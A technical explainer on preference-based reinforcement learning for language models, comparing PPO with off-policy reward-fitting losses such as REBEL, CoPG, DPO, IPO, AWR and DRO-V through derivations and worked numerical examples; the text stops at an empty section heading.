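# Off-policy reward-fitting alternatives to PPO in reinforcement learning from preferences

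## Learning from preferences, PPO, and the need for fresh samples

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, a second network learns from their choices to score any response, and an optimisation algorithm then changes the language model so that its responses score higher. The standard algorithm for the last step has been Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which learns from responses the model has just written. A newer family of methods turns this step into a regression problem. A model's probabilities imply a reward for every response, and these methods train the model to make the implied reward agree with the scores. They drop some of PPO's components, and some can learn from text written by an older model, a different model or a person.

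RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also lists instruction tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Both kinds of reinforcement learning use the same optimisers, so much of the recent engineering comes from work on checkable problems.

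### From comparisons to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, gives a real example of a preference comparison. Asked who the South African president was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking the latest sources. The annotator preferred the second answer, but the choice doesn't show by how much. The reward model is trained on many thousands of such choices to assign a score r(x, y) to any prompt x and response y.

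The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two rewards. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l:

P(y_w beats y_l | x) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a half-trained reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 1.0. The formula predicts that an annotator will pick Ramaphosa with probability σ(1), about 0.73. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the formula assigned to the annotator's choice, which is 0.31 if the annotator picks Ramaphosa and 1.31 if they pick Zuma. Scores of 12 and 11 would produce the same prediction and the same loss. Comparisons therefore determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, so any method that relies on the absolute level of a score is using information the comparisons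 do not contain.

Developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model, replacing its output layer with one that produces a single number. Lambert notes that they mostly train it for one pass over the comparisons to avoid overfitting.

### The objective and its gradient

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the language model is a policy, a probability distribution π(y|x) over complete responses. Pushing its expected reward as high as possible would be a mistake. The reward model is an approximation from a finite set of comparisons, and a policy that moves far enough can raise its score while people like its responses less. The name for this failure is overoptimisation. So the objective subtracts a penalty for leaving a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood after instruction tuning:

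maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes it. With β = 0.1, a response that the policy makes twenty times as probable as the reference does incurs a penalty of 0.1 × ln 20, about 0.30, so a score of 2.0 counts as 1.7. The best policy under this objective has an exact formula, from which the implied reward is derived. PPO does not use that formula and instead improves the policy by gradient steps.

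Write R(y) for the penalised reward of a response and θ for the policy's parameters. For one prompt the objective is the sum of π_θ(y|x) R(y) over every possible text, which is far too many terms to compute. The way round this is the identity ∇π = π ∇log π:

∇ Σ_y π_θ(y|x) R(y) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) R(y) ∇log π_θ(y|x) = E[R(y) ∇log π_θ(y|x)], with y drawn from π_θ

(The penalty inside R also depends on θ, but its own derivative averages to zero, because the average of ∇log π_θ is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1.)

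The right-hand side is an average, so we can estimate it by sampling responses from the model, scoring them, multiplying each score by the gradient of that response's log-probability, and taking the mean. But this mean gives each response the correct weight on average, π_θ(y|x), only if the current policy generated the samples. If the current policy produces response A one time in ten, but the data come from an older model that produced it half the time, the mean gives A five times its proper weight and no longer estimates the gradient of the objective.

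Even with fresh responses, the gradient estimate is noisy. If every response to a prompt scores between 11 and 12, the formula raises the probability of whatever the model wrote, and the useful information is in the small differences between scores. Subtracting a baseline b from the reward R helps reduce this noise. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (Cai, 2025) shows that a baseline that does not depend on the sampled text leaves the expected gradient unchanged, again because probabilities sum to 1. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage.

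### Importance ratios and PPO's clip

Generating responses is slow, so engineers prefer to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the model being trained differs slightly from the one that generated the batch. The standard correction is to weight each sample by its importance ratio, π_θ(y|x) / μ(y|x), where μ is the policy that produced the data. Response A above gets a ratio of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, which corrects for it appearing five times as often in the data as it would under the current policy.

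This correction is exact on average but can be useless for long text. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so its ratio is a product of token ratios. If each token's ratio is either 1.1 or 0.9, with equal chance and independently of the others, the average response ratio is 1 for any length T, but the variance is 1.01^T − 1. That is about 0.1 for 10 tokens, 1.7 for 100, and roughly 21,000 for 1,000. At 1,000 tokens, the median ratio is about 0.007, and the average is 1 only because of rare responses with enormous weights, most of which won't appear in a batch of realistic size.

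Practical algorithms therefore avoid the full product of token ratios. PPO applies a ratio to each token separately, which keeps variance down but ignores how changes to earlier tokens alter the chance of reaching later ones. The more recent Group Sequence Policy Optimization uses the geometric mean of a response's token ratios, so its correction is also inexact. Lambert reports that even single-token ratios behave erratically on long responses and in large sparse models, where one outlier can dominate an update.

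PPO's answer to large ratios is the clip. For each token, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) defines the quantity to maximise as

min( ρ A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where ρ is the token's probability now divided by its probability when the response was sampled, A is its advantage, and ε is a small constant, often 0.2.

For example, a token might have probability 0.30 at sampling and an advantage of +2. If its probability is 0.39 after some gradient steps, then ρ = 1.3, the unclipped term is 2.6, and the clipped term is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The minimum is 2.4, which no longer depends on ρ, so the gradient is zero and this sample stops raising the token's probability. If the probability had instead fallen to 0.21 (ρ = 0.7), the unclipped term would be 1.4 and the clipped term 1.6. The minimum would then be the unclipped term, and the gradient would raise the probability again.

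If the same token has an advantage of −1, the clip again limits only movement in the direction the advantage favours, which is now downward. At ρ = 0.7, the unclipped term is −0.7 and the clipped term is −0.8. The minimum is the clipped term, so the sample stops lowering the token's probability. At ρ = 1.3, the unclipped term is −1.3 and the clipped term is −1.2. The minimum is the unclipped term, so the full downward push remains.

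*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes PPO's clipping as an approximate trust region that requires less computation than the second-order calculations PPO's predecessor used to limit each update. Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *OR ELSE*, point out that the clip puts no hard bound on the size of a step, on the KL divergence or on drift over many updates. All tokens share the same parameters, so gradients from other tokens keep changing the probability of a token whose own gradient is zero. Clipping can also limit learning from a rare but important token, such as a key step in an argument, because its probability ratio can quickly leave the clipping interval, after which that batch no longer directly raises its probability.

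PPO's clip has no effect when a recipe takes only one gradient step per batch, because every ratio equals 1 on the first step. Lambert says that PPO is often run this way on language models, and the KL penalty then restrains the policy. Other recipes take more steps. Training for Tülu 3, a family of open models, used four update passes per batch at 8 and 70 billion parameters, but only one at 405 billion to keep training stable. DAPO, a method for training reasoning models, takes sixteen gradient steps per batch. A comparison that credits a new method with "removing clipping" therefore needs to show that the PPO baseline was clipping.

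### Four networks, or fewer

PPO for language models uses four networks. It trains the policy, which generates the responses. A frozen reference policy supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty, and a frozen reward model scores finished responses. The value network, usually another full-size language model, is trained to predict at each token the reward the response will earn, and its prediction serves as the baseline. In Lambert's example, the value network predicts 0.45 at the first token of a response that earns a reward of 0.73. Leaving the penalty aside, that token's advantage is 0.28, and the advantages of later tokens shrink as the predictions improve. Most implementations use generalized advantage estimation, which blends such full-length differences with shorter-range ones to reduce noise. The trainer can store the sampling policy's token probabilities alongside the text, so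 it doesn't need a fifth network for them.

The value network is hard to justify. It needs memory for its gradients and optimiser state as well as its weights, and Lambert says that research has not settled how best to train one from a language model.

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) remove PPO's value network. They sample several responses to the same prompt and compute the baseline from their rewards. Suppose four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6. RLOO compares each with the mean of the other three, so the best has an advantage of 6 − 2 = 4 and the worst has 1 − 3.67 = −2.67. GRPO subtracts the group mean of 3 and divides by the standard deviation of 1.87, which gives +1.60 and −1.07. Both methods give every token in a response the same advantage, whereas PPO estimates a separate one for each token. GRPO keeps PPO's importance ratio and clipping,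 which RLOO drops.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the reward differences within a group. The effect is clearest in groups of two, where the advantages are plus and minus the same constant whatever the gap, so scores of 3.00 and 3.02 push the policy as hard as scores of 1 and 5.

Lambert counts three language-model copies for PPO and two for GRPO, excluding the reward model. GRPO often needs many more responses per prompt than PPO, which offsets part of this advantage.

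### Where the responses come from

Training is on-policy when the responses come from the current policy and off-policy when they come from any other. Offline training is the extreme off-policy case, in which the dataset is fixed. Delayed data are nearly on-policy because the responses come from a version of the policy only a few updates old.

Large training runs now routinely have a delay between generating samples and training on them. Engineers put generation and training on separate processors and run both continuously, because otherwise every processor sits idle until the longest response in the batch is finished, and a reasoning model can write 10,000 to 100,000 tokens for one answer. Even without this delay, training would not be exactly on-policy, because the software that generates text and the software that trains use different numerical routines and compute slightly different probabilities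 from identical parameters. A common correction is truncated importance sampling, which weights samples by the ratio of the two probabilities but caps that ratio. The open-source framework Open Instruct sets the cap at 2.

Importance ratios help much less at the offline end. They require μ(y|x), the probability with which the source produced the response, which does not exist for text written by people. Reweighting also cannot recover a good response that the source never writes. This is a problem of coverage, the extent to which the sampling policy gives probability to the responses a better policy would write, and changing the loss does not solve it.

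Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the best-known offline method. It trains the policy on labelled pairs of responses without fitting a separate reward model and, in its basic form, without generating any text. Its loss is the Bradley–Terry loss from above, with each response's score replaced by β times the log of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference. Training needs only these two models, and the reference's probabilities can be computed once and stored. Each label records only which response won, so DPO treats narrow and wide wins the same. Lambert reads the controlled comparisons as showing that DPO and its variants come out "a hair behind" reinforcement learning, and that the starting model and the data matter far more than the choice of algorithm. An online version of DPO applies the same loss to pairs the current policy has just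 written, so the choice of loss is separate from the choice of data source.

### Measuring stability and sample efficiency

Calling one of these methods more "stable" than PPO can mean at least three things: that its final results vary less when only the random seed changes, that its runs collapse less often (the reward crashes or the text degenerates), or that its results are less sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, β or the number of steps per batch. A method may be stable in one of these senses but not in another.

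Variation across seeds is easy to report but also easy to over-interpret. Rane and colleagues replaced the clip with a smooth alternative on a 1-billion-parameter model, with three seeds per method. In GRPO with groups of two, the standard deviation of the final reward score fell from 0.080 to 0.027, while the mean fell from 0.488 to 0.457. In PPO, the same change raised the mean from 0.195 to 0.500 and the standard deviation from 0.110 to 0.158. Three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. If the results are normally distributed and the true standard deviations are equal, a threefold ratio like GRPO's would occur by chance about one time in five. The scores also come from the reward model used in training, so overoptimisation could inflate them.

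The same model's benchmark score varies between evaluation runs. Lambert reproduces measurements by the developers of Olmo 3, an open model, who tested 14 models three times each. The typical standard deviation was 0.22 points on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but 1.24 on AlpacaEval 3, where a language model judges chat responses. A one-point lead on AlpacaEval 3 from a single run is therefore almost no evidence that one model is better than another.

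Sample efficiency is the quality a method reaches for a given amount of data, which can be measured in responses generated, reward-model queries, or hours of computing. These measures can differ sharply. Training on each batch four times instead of once cuts the responses needed for a given number of gradient steps to a quarter, but it saves little time if the gradient steps take most of that time. Training on a fixed dataset of scored responses generates no new responses and queries the reward model once per response, in advance. The dataset still had to be produced, often by running a larger model, and a count that starts when training starts omits that work.

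## Derivation: the reward a policy implies and the loss on pairs of responses

The penalised objective that PPO optimises by gradient steps has an exact solution. We can't compute it for a language model because it involves a sum over every possible text, but we can check whether a model matches it on any two responses, whoever wrote them. The reward-fitting losses come from this check.

### The best policy and the reward it implies

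For one prompt x, the objective is the average of r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. Consider the policy that multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

The normaliser Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of this policy:

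r(x,y) = β log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

If we substitute this for r in the objective of any policy π, the reference probabilities cancel and we get

objective = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π\* is the single best policy. It attains the maximum value, β log Z(x), known as the soft value of the prompt. Every other policy falls short of this maximum by exactly β times its KL divergence from π\*.

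*Contrastive Policy Gradient* (Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) uses an example small enough to solve by hand, with three possible responses whose rewards are 2.5, 2 and 1. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, and β is 0.5.

| Response | Reward | exp(r/β) | Optimal probability | β log(π\*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 148.4 | 0.705 | 0.375 |
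| 2 | 2.0 | 54.6 | 0.260 | −0.125 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 7.4 | 0.035 | −1.125 |

Each number in the last column is the reward in the second column minus β log Z, which is 2.125. Responses 1 and 2 therefore differ by 0.5 in both columns, responses 2 and 3 by 1.0, and responses 1 and 3 by 1.5. The optimal policy also keeps some probability on the worse responses. A policy that always gave response 1 would get a reward of 2.5 but a penalty of 0.5 × ln 3, or 0.549, for a net value of 1.951. The reference policy has a net value of 1.833, and the optimal policy 2.125.

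Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, credit the formula for π\* to work from 2008. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used it in reverse to get a reward from a policy. Any policy π has an implied reward, β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), for which it would already be optimal. Rafailov and colleagues also proved, under mild assumptions, that every reward function takes this form for some policy once we subtract the right constant for each prompt. Comparisons don't determine that constant, so in principle a language model can represent any reward that a separate reward model could learn from comparisons.

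### Two responses cancel the normaliser

Gao and colleagues start from a loss that is the squared difference between the reward model's score and the sum of the implied reward and β log Z(x). This loss is impractical to compute exactly because the normaliser Z(x) is a sum of about 10^470 terms for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens.

But Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the response. For two responses y and y′ to the same prompt, subtracting one equation from the other removes it:

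r(x,y) − r(x,y′) = β log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − β log(π\*(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x))

Write Δr for the left side, the gap between the two scores. Write h for the right side with the policy in training, π_θ, in place of π\*, so that h is the gap between the two implied rewards. The paired squared loss is then

L = (Δr − h)²

Computing the loss takes two scores and four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference. The loss doesn't use the probability with which the source generated each response, so the responses can come from a person or from a model whose probabilities nobody recorded. It also doesn't need a label for which response won. A tie is still informative, because Δr = 0 means the policy should give the two responses the same probability ratio as the reference does.

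Differentiating gives

∇L = −2β (Δr − h) (∇log π_θ(y|x) − ∇log π_θ(y′|x))

The factor Δr − h is the residual, and its sign sets the direction of the update. Suppose training starts at the uniform reference and the pair is responses 1 and 3. Then Δr is 1.5 and h is 0, so a gradient step raises the probability of response 1 relative to response 3. If the policy has overshot to (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), the implied gap h is 0.5 × ln 90 = 2.25 and the residual is −0.75, so the step lowers that relative probability. This correction is the argument for doing without PPO's clip, which would only stop such a sample from pushing the policy further.

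At π\* the residual is zero for every pair, so π\* minimises the loss whether the data contain the pair (1, 3) once or a thousand times. This holds only if the policy can represent π\*. A network that can't fit every pair will fit the common pairs better, so the result then depends on where the responses came from. A response that appears in no pair has no equation of its own, so its probability depends on how the network generalises. Flet-Berliac and colleagues prove that π\* is the only solution when the reference and both sources of responses give positive probability to the same texts.

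### REBEL and CoPG: one loss, two references

REBEL (regression to relative rewards) applies the paired loss in rounds, and its reference is always the policy from the end of the previous round. Gao and colleagues write 1/η for β. Round t has four steps:

1. For each prompt, sample one response y from the current policy π_t and a second response y′ from a base distribution μ, which can be a fixed dataset or π_t itself.
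2. Score both with the reward model.
3. Minimise the paired squared loss with π_t as the reference.
4. Call the result π_{t+1} and begin again.

The base distribution μ determines how much off-policy data REBEL uses. If μ is a dataset, one response in each pair is off-policy. In their main experiments, however, Gao and colleagues set μ to the current policy, so both responses are on-policy. In one variant, they sample five responses from the current policy and pair the best with the worst, which widens the reward gap.

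Contrastive Policy Gradient (CoPG) keeps the starting model as its reference throughout. Flet-Berliac and colleagues present it as a form of policy gradient, and their formula doesn't look like a squared loss. They define a reward with half the usual penalty,

R_{β/2}(y) = r(y) − (β/2) log(π_θ(y) / π_ref(y)),

and for each pair they maximise

ℓ = (R_{β/2}(y) − R_{β/2}(y′)) log(π_θ(y) / π_ref(y)) + (R_{β/2}(y′) − R_{β/2}(y)) log(π_θ(y′) / π_ref(y′))

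(They call ℓ a loss, but training has to increase it.) The two brackets are equal and opposite. The first is Δr − h/2, and the difference between the two logarithms is h/β, so the whole expression collapses to

ℓ = (1/β) (Δr · h − h²/2)

Its gradient is

∇ℓ = (1/β) (Δr − h) ∇h = (Δr − h) (∇log π_θ(y) − ∇log π_θ(y′))

Comparing this with the gradient of the squared loss gives ∇L = −2β ∇ℓ, so increasing ℓ and decreasing L are the same update, up to a constant that the learning rate can absorb. The penalty in R has half strength because differentiating h² brings down a factor of 2, which restores the full β in the gradient. Completing the square shows the same equivalence without calculus, since ℓ = (Δr² − (Δr − h)²) / (2β) and Δr² doesn't depend on the policy.

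When both responses are freshly sampled from the current policy, the pair gradient is exactly the RLOO gradient for two samples, with the KL penalty included in the reward. RLOO's derivation requires fresh samples, but the squared loss justifies using the same formula on samples from other sources.

So REBEL and CoPG differ in the reference and in their usual source of data, and the reference changes where training ends up. With a fixed reference, the target is π_ref exp(r/β)/Z however long training lasts. With a moving reference, each round multiplies the previous answer by exp(r/β) again. If every round solved its regression exactly, the policy after T rounds would be proportional to π_0 exp(T r/β), where π_0 is the starting model. This is the fixed-reference solution with β divided by T. In the three-response example, the probabilities would go as follows:

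| Rounds | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.705 | 0.260 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.952 | 0.047 | 0.0001 |

The second-round policy scores 2.078 on the original objective, which penalises leaving the uniform reference, less than the first round's 2.125. REBEL's β therefore limits the size of each step but not the total distance from the starting model. The policy would keep improving if the reward were perfect, but with a learned reward model the risk of overoptimisation rises, and something else has to stop the process, such as a limit on the number of rounds. Another option is to subtract λ log(π_t/π_0) from the score before each round. If λ is smaller than β and each round is solved exactly, the policy converges to one proportional to π_0 exp(r/λ), so λ sets the final distance from the starting model and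 β sets how quickly the policy gets there.

A fixed reference policy suits a fixed dataset because its log-probabilities never change, so the trainer can compute them once and store them. REBEL needs new log-probabilities each round, but it can save them right after sampling, so it doesn't have to keep a separate frozen network for the regression.

### A fixed gap gives IPO, and a label gives DPO

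Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed, trains on labelled pairs without a reward model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains the motive. DPO removes the learned reward model and with it a source of regularisation, so it may converge to a policy that always gives the same answer. For a preferred response y and a rejected response y′, IPO's loss is

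( log(π_θ(y) / π_ref(y)) − log(π_θ(y′) / π_ref(y′)) − 1/(2β) )²

Multiplying by β² turns this into (h − 1/2)², which is the paired squared loss with every reward gap set to one half. Flet-Berliac and colleagues make the substitution by giving every winner a reward of 1/4 and every loser −1/4. (Their main text omits a gradient sign from the right-hand side of the resulting identity. The proof in their appendix has it.)

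Setting every gap to the same number causes a problem only when there are three or more responses. If the labels always rank response 1 above 2 and 2 above 3, IPO's target for the gap in implied reward is 1/2 for all three pairs. But the gap between 1 and 3 must equal the sum of the other two, so no policy can meet all three targets, and the best fit depends on how often each pair occurs. If both responses in each pair are drawn uniformly, the best-fitting policy at β = 0.5 is (0.563, 0.289, 0.148). If they are drawn with frequencies (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), it is (0.490, 0.363, 0.147). The paired loss on scores avoids this problem because real reward gaps always add up in this way.

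In general, IPO's optimum is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(p(y)/β), where p(y) is the chance that y beats a response from the comparison source. In *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), that source is the reference policy itself, while *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes the solution as an explicit function of the sampling strategy and the reference policy. IPO can train on responses from any source, but its objective depends on that source.

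Both IPO and reward fitting set a margin relative to the reference, and that margin can be too small to reverse the reference's ranking. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) makes this point for IPO. At β = 0.1, IPO's target margin is a log-ratio of 5, a factor of about 148. If the reference makes the rejected response 400 times as probable as the preferred one, a policy with zero loss still makes it 2.7 times as probable. The same holds for reward fitting, with Δr/β as the margin. This compromise follows from the KL penalty rather than from poor optimisation, so even a perfectly fitted policy can produce the worse response more often.

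DPO puts the same implied gap h into a logistic loss, −log σ(h), where h is the implied reward of the preferred response minus that of the other. Its gradient pushes the two responses apart with a strength proportional to σ(−h), so a pair's influence shrinks as the policy ranks it correctly by a wider margin, but never reaches zero. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weighting can make the model degenerate. The table below gives the push on the pair (1, 3) when response 1 is labeled the winner. A positive number widens the gap. The columns omit each method's constant factor, so only the signs are comparable across a row.

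| Implied gap h | Reward fitting: 1.5 − h | IPO: 0.5 − h | DPO: σ(−h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 (the optimum) | 0 | −1.00 | 0.18 |
| 2.25 | −0.75 | −1.75 | 0.10 |

DPO stops at the right gap if the labels are sampled from the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model, response 1 beats response 3 with probability σ(1.5), about 0.82. Averaged over many labels of this pair, DPO's push is 0.82 − σ(h), which is zero at h = 1.5, the same gap that reward fitting aims for. But a preference dataset usually has only one label per pair, and the loss on a single label is the same as it would be for a certain win. If a reward model does the ranking, every repeat of the pair gets the same label, and only the limits of the network or the end of training stop the gap from growing. Reward fitting gets the 1.5 directly from the scores, so it depends on the size of those scores being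 right, whereas DPO uses only their order.

### Reward-weighted likelihood gives a different answer

There is an older way to turn reward into regression, which is to imitate the responses in the data and give the good ones more weight. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, developed a version of it for simulated control tasks. In the notation used here, advantage-weighted regression (AWR) maximises

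E[exp(A(x,y)/β) log π_θ(y|x)], with y drawn from μ

where the advantage A uses the average reward under the sampling policy as its baseline. This looks much like reward fitting, since it uses no importance ratio and has an exponential of the reward in it. But its solution is different. A weighted likelihood is highest when the policy's probabilities are proportional to the total weight on each response, and that total is the weight times the frequency in the data:

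π(y|x) ∝ μ(y|x) exp(A(x,y)/β)

The sampling policy μ now replaces π_ref. In the three-response example, suppose the responses appear in the data with frequencies (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). Multiplying these by the weights exp(r/β) gives 14.8, 10.9 and 5.2, so training ends near (0.480, 0.353, 0.167) instead of (0.705, 0.260, 0.035). With frequencies (0.05, 0.05, 0.9), it ends near (0.442, 0.162, 0.396), and response 3 is more than twice as probable as response 2 despite having half the reward. More data from the same source won't correct this, because these are the exact solutions.

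Peng and colleagues derive AWR from the goal of improving on the sampling policy μ while staying close to it. Their samples come from a replay buffer, a store of the learner's own recent attempts, so staying close to μ is reasonable. It is less reasonable when the samples come from weaker models and the developer wants to stay close to a well-tuned starting model.

The baseline multiplies every weight for a given prompt by the same factor, so it matters only when training on more than one prompt. Without a baseline, at β = 0.5, a prompt whose responses all score one point higher than another's would get e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight, even if all its responses were equally good. The paired loss avoids this problem because it uses only differences within a prompt. Peng and colleagues found the baseline crucial in their experiments, and they also cap the weights because the exponentials occasionally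 become very large.

To reach the fixed-reference optimum by weighted likelihood, one would have to multiply each weight by π_ref(y|x)/μ(y|x). In the example, these factors are 3.33, 1.67 and 0.48, and applying them gives the optimum, (0.705, 0.260, 0.035). But this factor is again an importance ratio, which has high variance on long responses and requires μ's probabilities.

Direct Advantage Regression (DAR) goes part of the way. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, use two penalties, one of strength α for leaving the starting model and one of strength β for leaving the current policy π_t. The optimum combines the two anchors:

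π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(α/(α+β)) · π_t(y|x)^(β/(α+β)) · exp(A(x,y)/(α+β))

Converting this to a weighted likelihood on samples from π_t gives the weight (π_ref/π_t)^(α/(α+β)) · exp(A/(α+β)). The first factor is an importance ratio raised to a power below 1. In DAR's main runs α is 10% of α + β, so a response ten times as probable under π_t as under the reference has its weight multiplied by 0.1^0.1, or 0.79, instead of the 0.1 that a full correction would use. This keeps the variance down, but the sampling policy still has most of the influence. If the sampling policy in the three-response example is (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) and α + β is 0.5, one exact round of DAR gives (0.507, 0.348, 0.145), only slightly better than plain weighting.

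DAR removes the rest of the dependence by repeating the update, sampling from the latest policy each round. With exact updates, each round keeps 90% of the previous policy's influence in the exponent, so about a tenth of the starting policy's influence remains after 22 rounds. The policy converges to one proportional to π_ref exp(r/α). This only works with fresh samples, because on a fixed dataset from another source the weights would correct for the wrong sampler.

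The practical algorithm also departs from this formula. He and colleagues rescale advantages to a standard deviation of 1, set α + β to 0.05 and cap the weights at 20. Ignoring the reference factor, a response reaches the cap when its advantage is 0.05 × ln 20, or about 0.15 standard deviations above average. At 0.15 below average, its weight is 0.05. With these settings, DAR comes close to imitating all better-than-average responses equally and ignoring the rest, so its results are weak evidence about the exponential weights in the derivation.

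*DDO-RM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) removes the data frequencies in another way. It takes a finite list of candidate responses to a prompt and computes the policy's distribution p over that list alone. It then sets a target q_i ∝ p_i exp(η r_i/τ), where η is a step size and τ a temperature, and trains the policy to match it by cross-entropy. Each candidate counts once, regardless of how often its source would generate it, so the source matters only in determining which responses are on the list. With all three responses on the list, a uniform p and η/τ = 2, the target is the correct (0.705, 0.260, 0.035). If the list holds only responses 2 and 3, the target still gives their correct ratio, e² to 1.

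With two candidates, DDO-RM is close to the paired loss. The policy meets its target when the log-ratio of the two probabilities has moved by η Δr/τ, as in a round of REBEL, but the loss is logistic with a soft label instead of squared. It differs in two other ways. Zhang and colleagues compute p from the average log-probability per token, not the total, so a 10-token response and a 200-token response that both average −1 count as equally likely, even though the model makes the shorter one e^190 times as probable. The target is therefore not the KL-regularised optimum over complete responses. DDO-RM also recomputes the target from the current policy at every update, so the reference moves at every step and the policy is pushed towards the highest-scoring candidate for as long as training continues.

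There is little evidence for DDO-RM so far. Averaged over three seeds on a 410-million-parameter model, DDO-RM ranked 56.0% of held-out pairs correctly and DPO ranked 52.4% correctly, where guessing would get 50%. Zhang and colleagues call PPO with the same reward model the fairer comparison, but they have not yet run it.

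## Derivation: losses for single responses, groups and tokens

The paired loss needs two scored responses to the same prompt. Logs from a deployed chatbot usually hold only one response per prompt, perhaps with a thumbs up or down. Without a second response to subtract, the normaliser no longer cancels. At the optimum, a response's score is its implied reward plus the soft value of the prompt, V\*(x) = β log Z(x), so fitting a single response requires an estimate of V\*(x).

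Researchers have trained a network to predict the log-partition term for each prompt, left the term out, replaced it with an average over several responses, or estimated it before training. How much an error in this term matters depends on where the responses came from.

### Learning the soft value

Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, train a second network V_φ alongside the policy. They call the method DRO-V (Direct Reward Optimisation with a value function). Write δ for what is left of the score after subtracting the predicted soft value and the implied reward:

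δ = r(x,y) − V_φ(x) − β log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

The loss is ½ E[δ²], with y drawn from the sampling policy μ. Its two gradients use the same residual:

∇_φ L = −E[δ ∇V_φ(x)]

∇_θ L = −β E[δ ∇log π_θ(y|x)]

If a response scores higher than the two networks together predict, δ is positive and a gradient step raises both the predicted value of the prompt and the probability of the response. In practice, Richemond and colleagues divide the policy gradient by β because the loss is much more sensitive to one network than to the other.

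Training can recover Z(x) through V_φ without computing it directly, because a language model's probabilities always sum to 1. If δ is zero for every possible response, then π_θ must equal π_ref exp((r − V_φ)/β), and only one value of V_φ makes that expression sum to 1. Richemond and colleagues use this to prove that (π\*, V\*) is the only optimum when μ and π_ref give positive probability to the same responses.

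The theorem assumes that the loss covers every response to every prompt. Suppose instead that the dataset has exactly one response per prompt and V_φ is large enough to memorise the scores. Setting V_φ(x) = r(x,y) and leaving the policy at the reference then gives a loss of zero, even though the policy has learned nothing. DRO-V therefore depends on V_φ generalising between similar prompts, so that it predicts the reward of a typical response rather than the reward of the one in the dataset.

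When responses come from μ, the average of ∇log π_θ is generally not zero, so changing V_φ changes the direction of training. V_φ resembles the baseline in a policy gradient, but a baseline can be changed without affecting the average update only when responses are freshly sampled from π_θ.

The three-response example from the last section shows how serious this problem can be. The rewards are 2.5, 2 and 1, the reference is uniform, and β is 0.5. Suppose the responses appear in the data with frequencies (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). At the start of training, with V_φ = 0, the average step changes the three logits (the network's outputs before they become probabilities) in proportion to (−0.20, −0.05, +0.25). It raises the logit of the worst response because that response is common and its score is positive. With V_φ at 1.35, the average score in the data, the step is proportional to (+0.115, +0.130, −0.245),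 which lowers that logit and raises the other two. The best V_φ then rises from 1.35 to the true soft value of 2.125 as the policy improves.

The penalty also changes form. Expanding the policy gradient gives one term that increases r − V_φ and another that shrinks the square of log(π_θ/π_ref) over the data. The second term has the same gradient as the KL penalty only on fresh samples.

Richemond and colleagues also bound the damage from a wrong value estimate. Hold V fixed, let π_V be the policy that minimises the loss given that V, and let V^π(x) be the average of r − β log(π/π_ref) over μ, which is the best value for a policy π. Then for every response

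|log(π_V(y|x) / π\*(y|x))| ≤ (2/β) max_y |(V^{π_V}(x) − V(x)) (1 − π_V(y|x)/μ(y|x))|

The right side is zero if the value is correct. It is also zero if the final policy matches the sampling policy, since V is then only a baseline. The guarantee is weak for text because the maximum is over all responses, and a response that is 100 times as probable under the policy as under μ multiplies the error in V by 99.

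### Leaving it out or holding it constant

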